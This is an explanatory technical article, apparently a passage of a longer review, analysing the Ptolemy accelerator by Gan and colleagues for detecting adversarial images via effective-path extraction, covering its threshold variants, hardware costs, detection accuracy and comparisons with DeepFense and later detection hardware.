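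### Extracting neurons on the way forward

Forward extraction starts as soon as a layer finishes, without waiting for the predicted class. The processor ranks the layer's output neurons by value and selects the largest while the next layer's inference runs. With an absolute threshold, it can skip the ranking and select every neuron whose value is above φ.

With forward extraction, the processor selects neurons in the hidden layers before the network has predicted anything, so the path no longer traces what contributed to the prediction. The selection would be the same whichever class had the highest logit. It depends on the neurons' values and ignores their outgoing weights, so the path can include neurons that feed only into tiny weights and miss neurons with small values that a large weight makes important. The predicted class only determines which class path the detector uses for comparison.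 That class path must also come from forward extraction, so a user can't reuse class paths from a backward trace.

A forward path is therefore closer to the lists of activated neurons in *DeepXplore* than to an effective path. *DeepXplore* found that two images of the same digit share more activated neurons than two images of different digits. This may be why a forward path is still useful for detection.

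### One layer, four variants

Gan and colleagues tested four combinations of these choices.

- **BwCu** runs backwards with a cumulative threshold, like the original trace.
- **BwAb** runs backwards with an absolute threshold.
- **FwAb** runs forwards with an absolute threshold.
- **Hybrid** runs backwards, with a cumulative threshold in the second half of the network and an absolute one in the first half.

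The system doesn't allow forward and backward extraction in the same network, because the two selections could disagree at the layer where they meet.

In their conference slides, Gan and colleagues show the full layer from their earlier example of a neuron with a value of 0.46. The layer has five inputs and three outputs, and the trace has reached the second output.

| Input | Value | Weight to the traced neuron | Partial sum |
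|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.21 |
| Total | | | 0.46 |

Suppose θ is 0.6, φ is 0.07 for partial sums, and φ is 0.35 for the neuron values that FwAb checks.

| Variant | Inputs kept | Share of the neuron's value |
|---|---|---|
| BwCu | 4 and 5 | 65% |
| BwAb | 2, 4 and 5 | 83% |
| FwAb | 2 and 4 | 37% |
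| Hybrid, layer in the second half | 4 and 5 | 65% |
| Hybrid, layer in the first half | 2, 4 and 5 | 83% |

FwAb leaves out input 5, which supplies nearly half of the traced neuron's value. It also selects the layer's third output, which has a value of 0.44, although the backward trace didn't reach that neuron.

The BwAb result depends heavily on φ. At φ = 0.1 it keeps only input 5, and at φ = 0.25 it keeps nothing. It also depends on the overall signal strength. If every input doubles, BwCu still keeps inputs 4 and 5, but BwAb at φ = 0.07 also keeps input 1. A change in an image's contrast could therefore change its path even if the inputs' relative sizes stay the same. A programmer can set φ separately for each layer, which helps with differences between layers but not with differences between images. Gan and colleagues say that detection accuracy varies with φ much as it does with θ,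 but they omit the measurements for lack of space.

It isn't entirely clear what FwAb compares with φ. Gan and colleagues say that forward extraction ranks output values, but they also say that absolute thresholds are applied to partial sums, whether extraction runs forward or backward. Testing output values would take only 50,176 comparisons in the convolutional layer with 28.9 million multiplications, which should hardly slow inference. FwAb slows ResNet18 much more than this would, and it needs as much extra memory as BwAb, so it may test partial sums. Even then, it would count contributions to any neuron in the next layer, not just to those that lead to the prediction.

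### Turning the trace into a program

Programmers describe the detector in Python. They choose one direction for the whole network and a selection rule for each layer. A compiler then translates the description into instructions for the accelerator. Each instruction is 24 bits long and does a fairly large job, such as running inference on a layer or sorting a list. For BwCu, the main loop works as follows:

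1. Find the next neuron on the path and multiply its value by θ to get the target.
2. Find the neuron's receptive field.
3. Sort the partial sums from that field.
4. Add them up from the largest until the total reaches the target.
5. Go back to step 1 until no neurons are left in the layer.

Other instructions turn the selected neurons into a string of bits and compare it with the class path. The longest program has about 30 instructions and occupies less than 100 bytes.

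The compiler reorders the instructions so that different parts of the chip can work at the same time. In forward extraction, the chip selects neurons from one layer while it runs inference on the next. Suppose a network has three layers and inference takes 10 milliseconds per layer. If extraction takes 4 milliseconds per layer, running all the steps in turn takes 42 milliseconds. With overlap it takes 34, because only the last layer's extraction happens after inference. If extraction takes 15 milliseconds per layer, the total with overlap is 55 milliseconds, nearly twice the inference time. Overlap therefore hides extraction time well only when extraction is faster than inference.

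BwCu can't overlap with inference, but the compiler can overlap BwCu's work on different neurons. While one circuit adds up the sorted partial sums for one neuron, another sorts the partial sums for the next.

### Recomputing partial sums

BwCu needs the partial sums themselves, not just one bit for each. Since the trace uses fewer than 5% of them, Gan and colleagues discard the partial sums during inference and recompute them for each neuron on the path when the trace reaches it.

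In the example convolutional layer, if 3% of the output neurons are on the path, the chip recomputes about 870,000 partial sums, which take up 1.7 MB instead of 58 MB. Recomputation is slow, however, because it uses only one of the 20 rows of multipliers. If inference keeps all 20 rows busy, repeating 3% of the multiplications takes about 60% as long as the layer's inference did.

Gan and colleagues report how much extra off-chip memory each approach needs:

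| Network | BwCu with recomputation | BwAb and FwAb |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 12.8 MB | 1.6 MB |
| ResNet18 | 17.6 MB | 2.2 MB |
| VGG19 | 148.0 MB | 18.5 MB |

The values in the last column are lower than the paper's description of absolute thresholds suggests. AlexNet has about 714 million partial sums, so one bit for each would take 89 MB. The chip may reuse the same memory for several layers or keep bits for only some of the partial sums, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

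They also report less than 0.1% extra memory traffic, which is hard to reconcile with the 12.8 MB for BwCu. AlexNet's weights take about 122 MB at two bytes each. If inference reads each weight once, writing another 12.8 MB increases traffic by about 10%.

### The added circuits

The basic accelerator has a 20 × 20 array of multiply-accumulate units. Each unit multiplies an input by a weight and adds the product to a running total. Gan and colleagues add a comparator to each unit, along with a switch that lets the unit output either a partial sum or the one-bit result of a comparison with φ.

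A separate block called the path constructor does the sorting. Some receptive fields contain tens of thousands of neurons, so the path constructor splits each list of partial sums into short pieces, sorts the pieces and merges them. Its two sort units each handle 16 numbers at a time using a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons and swaps. Because the sequence doesn't depend on the numbers, it is easy to build as a circuit. A merge tree then combines up to 16 sorted pieces at once. A list of 576 partial sums starts as 36 pieces, which the tree merges into three and then into one.

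Lengthening the merge tree to 16 reduced BwCu's latency on AlexNet from 31.0 to 12.3 times that of inference, because the data passed through memory fewer times. It had almost no effect on power. Adding sort units hardly reduced latency, because memory access limits sorting, and it raised power considerably, since the sort units already account for a third of the total.

The additions increase the chip's area by 5.2%, or 0.08 square millimetres. Extra on-chip memory accounts for 3.9 percentage points of the increase, other logic for 0.9, and the modified multiply-accumulate units for 0.4. For a design with a 32 × 32 array, the increase is 6.4%.

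### Latency and energy

The table gives the total time and energy for inference and detection as multiples of the values for inference alone. AlexNet uses ImageNet, and ResNet18 uses CIFAR-100.

| Variant | AlexNet latency | ResNet18 latency | AlexNet energy | ResNet18 energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BwCu | 12.3 | 195.4 | 7.7 | 105.9 |
| Hybrid | 1.7 | 47.3 | 1.4 | 36.1 |
| BwAb | 1.2 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
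| FwAb | 1.021 | 2.1 | 1.16 | Similar to BwAb |

Gan and colleagues call all of these figures "overhead", which could mean total or added time. For FwAb on AlexNet, the latency overhead is 2.1%, which must be added time. The multiples seem to be totals. Gan and colleagues label BwCu's 12.3 "normalized to inference" in one table. It also equals the three-layer trace's 1.1 multiplied by 11.2, the reported ratio between the full trace and the three-layer one, and that calculation works only if 1.1 is a total. Gan's doctoral thesis, *Improving Fault Tolerance of Computing Systems for Autonomous Machines* (2023), repeats these results and plots FwAb's latency on AlexNet on a scale from 1.00 to 1.04. FwAb therefore adds 2.1% to the inference time on AlexNet but about 110% on ResNet18.

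Replacing the cumulative threshold (BwCu) with an absolute one (BwAb) saves by far the most time, removing about 98% of the added latency on AlexNet and 99% on ResNet18. Forward extraction then removes about 90% of the remainder on AlexNet, but only half on ResNet18, where extraction takes too long to overlap fully with inference.

With the original rule, hardware alone reduces the overhead much less. BwCu can use nearly all the new circuits and compiler optimisations, but it still takes 12.3 times as long as inference on AlexNet, compared with an overhead of 15.4 times for the software version. The two ratios are relative to different inference times, so the accelerator may well trace an image faster than the software does.

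Hybrid's results show that most of the sorting takes place in the early layers. On AlexNet, switching only the first four layers to an absolute threshold removes 94% of the added latency. The same change in the first half of ResNet18 removes 76%, but the remaining sorting still makes detection 47.3 times as slow as inference alone.

Forward extraction saves time but not energy, because it moves the extraction work into inference rather than eliminating it. On AlexNet it seems to use slightly more energy than BwAb, at 1.16 compared with about 1.1. Starting forward extraction at a later layer cuts energy use by 8.4% but doesn't reduce latency.

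### Detection accuracy

The absolute threshold barely reduces detection accuracy. On AlexNet, BwCu, BwAb and Hybrid have AUCs up to 0.02 higher than the original detector by Qiu and colleagues, and FwAb's is 0.03 lower. On ResNet18, no variant is more than 0.01 below the original. Evidently, the inputs selected for each neuron don't need to supply an exact share of that neuron's value, as long as the detector applies the same rule to new images and class paths.

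A loss of 0.03 in AUC could still matter. If the scores again follow bell curves of equal width, a fall from 0.93 to 0.90 reduces the share of adversarial images caught from about 67% to 57% when the cut-off flags 5% of normal images.

FwAb also has a higher AUC than the CDRP detector, by 0.06 on AlexNet and at least 0.14 on ResNet18, although it doesn't trace contributions to the prediction. This suggests that much of the advantage over CDRPs comes from comparing an image with a class path, not from the backward trace. The evidence isn't conclusive because the two detectors differ in other ways.

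Gan and colleagues also report that on DenseNet, another image classifier, they detected every adversarial image without flagging any normal ones. The best earlier method had an accuracy of 96% and flagged 3.8% of normal images. The DenseNet result is far better than their results on other networks, and they don't specify the attack, the dataset or the variant, so it is hard to interpret.

### The 2% figure

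The abstract of *Ptolemy* reports a detector overhead "as low as 2%", which is the latency that FwAb adds on AlexNet. FwAb is the least accurate of the four variants on that network, and it doesn't trace backward.

The added latency also depends on the speed of the accelerator. For FwAb on AlexNet, it rises from 2.1% with the basic design's 400 multipliers to 4.4% with a 32 × 32 array of 1,024, because faster inference leaves less time in which to hide the extraction. Data-centre accelerators can have tens of thousands of multipliers, so the overhead there could be considerably higher.

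For AlexNet, running BwCu on only the last three layers may be a better choice. It adds about 10% to the inference time and keeps the original selection rule, and Gan and colleagues report that its accuracy is 0.03 higher than the 2% version's. They say stopping early has similar effects on ResNet18, but they don't give the latency for that network. They also tested class paths on ResNet50 and Inception-V4 but don't report hardware latency for either.

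All these figures are estimates, because nobody manufactured the chip. Gan and colleagues described the circuits in detail, estimated their area and power with standard design tools, and used these estimates in a simulator that calculates how long each operation takes, cycle by cycle. This is normal practice in computer architecture research and works well for comparing designs under the same assumptions. A real chip could behave differently, for example if other programs compete for its memory.

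Other researchers can check the accuracy results more easily than the speed results. The code that Gan and colleagues released extracts paths, generates attacks and calculates AUCs, but its instructions don't mention a hardware design or the simulator.

### Comparison with DeepFense

Gan and colleagues also compare their system with *DeepFense* (Rouhani, Samragh and colleagues, 2017), which had already run on real hardware. *DeepFense* checks each image with extra networks called defenders, which run alongside the classifier. Each defender starts as a copy of the classifier. Further training makes its activations at a chosen layer cluster around a separate centre for each class. When the classifier predicts a class, the defender measures how far the image's activations are from that class's centre and flags the image if the distance is unusually large.

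An additional defender works on the pixels. For each class, it learns a dictionary of small image patches. It then rebuilds a new image from the patches for the predicted class and flags the image if the reconstruction is poor. Training uses only normal images, as it does for class paths.

More defenders improve detection but require more computation. Rouhani and colleagues ran their system on two FPGAs, chips that users can rewire for a particular task. At 1,400 images of house numbers per second, the larger FPGA could run eight defenders, while an embedded processor could run only one. The seven additional defenders raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.96.

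Gan and colleagues compared BwAb and FwAb with versions of DeepFense that had one, eight and 16 defenders, using ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. FwAb's AUC was on average 0.11 higher than the 16-defender version's. Against the C&W attack alone, its lead was only 0.03 (0.96 versus 0.93). BwAb and FwAb were also faster and used less energy than every version of DeepFense. Compared with the one-defender version, FwAb reduced latency overhead by 89% and energy overhead by 59%.

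The accuracy figures for DeepFense in this comparison come from its designers' published results, which may involve a different network. Gan and colleagues say that DeepFense used ResNet18 for CIFAR-10, but the 2017 DeepFense paper describes a custom convolutional network without skip connections. They cite a 2018 version, which might differ. Differences in the networks or attack settings could therefore explain some of the accuracy gap.

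The speed figures come from Gan and colleagues' own "best-effort" reimplementation of DeepFense on their simulated accelerator. FwAb takes 2.1 times as long as inference on ResNet18 with CIFAR-100. If the ratio is similar with CIFAR-10, an overhead 89% lower than DeepFense's means that the one-defender version of DeepFense takes more than ten times as long as inference. One defender is roughly a copy of the classifier, so it might be expected only to double the computation. Perhaps the patch dictionary, for which Rouhani and colleagues designed a special circuit, runs poorly on the simulated accelerator. If so, the comparison would underestimate how fast DeepFense can be on suitable hardware.

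### Later hardware

As of late 2026, there seems to be no later chip, FPGA design or GPU program for tracing effective paths. Researchers have continued to build hardware that detects adversarial images, but it uses other methods.

*HASI* (2021) runs the network several times with random noise in the model. This takes 6 to 20 times as long as ordinary inference on a GPU, but a modified accelerator reduces it to 1.6 times for ResNet50 and 1.99 times for VGG16. *DNNShield* (2022) also runs the network repeatedly, leaving out a random part of the model each time, and uses its own accelerator to limit the delay. It detected 86% of adversarial images on VGG16 and 88% on ResNet50. Both methods consist mostly of ordinary inference, which accelerators already handle well, while a backward trace also requires sorting.

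*GERALT* (Chen and Ray, 2023) saves time by sharing work between the detector and the classifier. A small detection network processes the image first, and the classifier's last layers then continue from its intermediate results instead of starting again from the pixels. On traffic signs, the front of a small network joined to the end of AlexNet reached 94.7% classification accuracy, compared with 93.6% for AlexNet alone. On an FPGA, the combined system ran about three times as fast as the same detection method without the sharing. *AdvScan* (2026) instead looks for signs of an adversarial image in the hardware's power consumption.

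*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) presents an algorithm that finds the k strongest paths through a network without checking every possible path. Its running time grows roughly linearly in practice. Each path is a single chain of neurons, so the algorithm doesn't directly replace the backward trace, which selects many inputs for each neuron.

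A GPU version of *Ptolemy*'s absolute-threshold variants would help separate the savings due to the algorithm from those due to the hardware. A version of FwAb that checks output values should be easy to build, because standard deep learning software gives access to each layer's outputs. BwAb would be harder, because GPU routines normally add up partial sums without exposing them. BwAb would need a custom routine that compares each partial sum with φ before adding it to the total.
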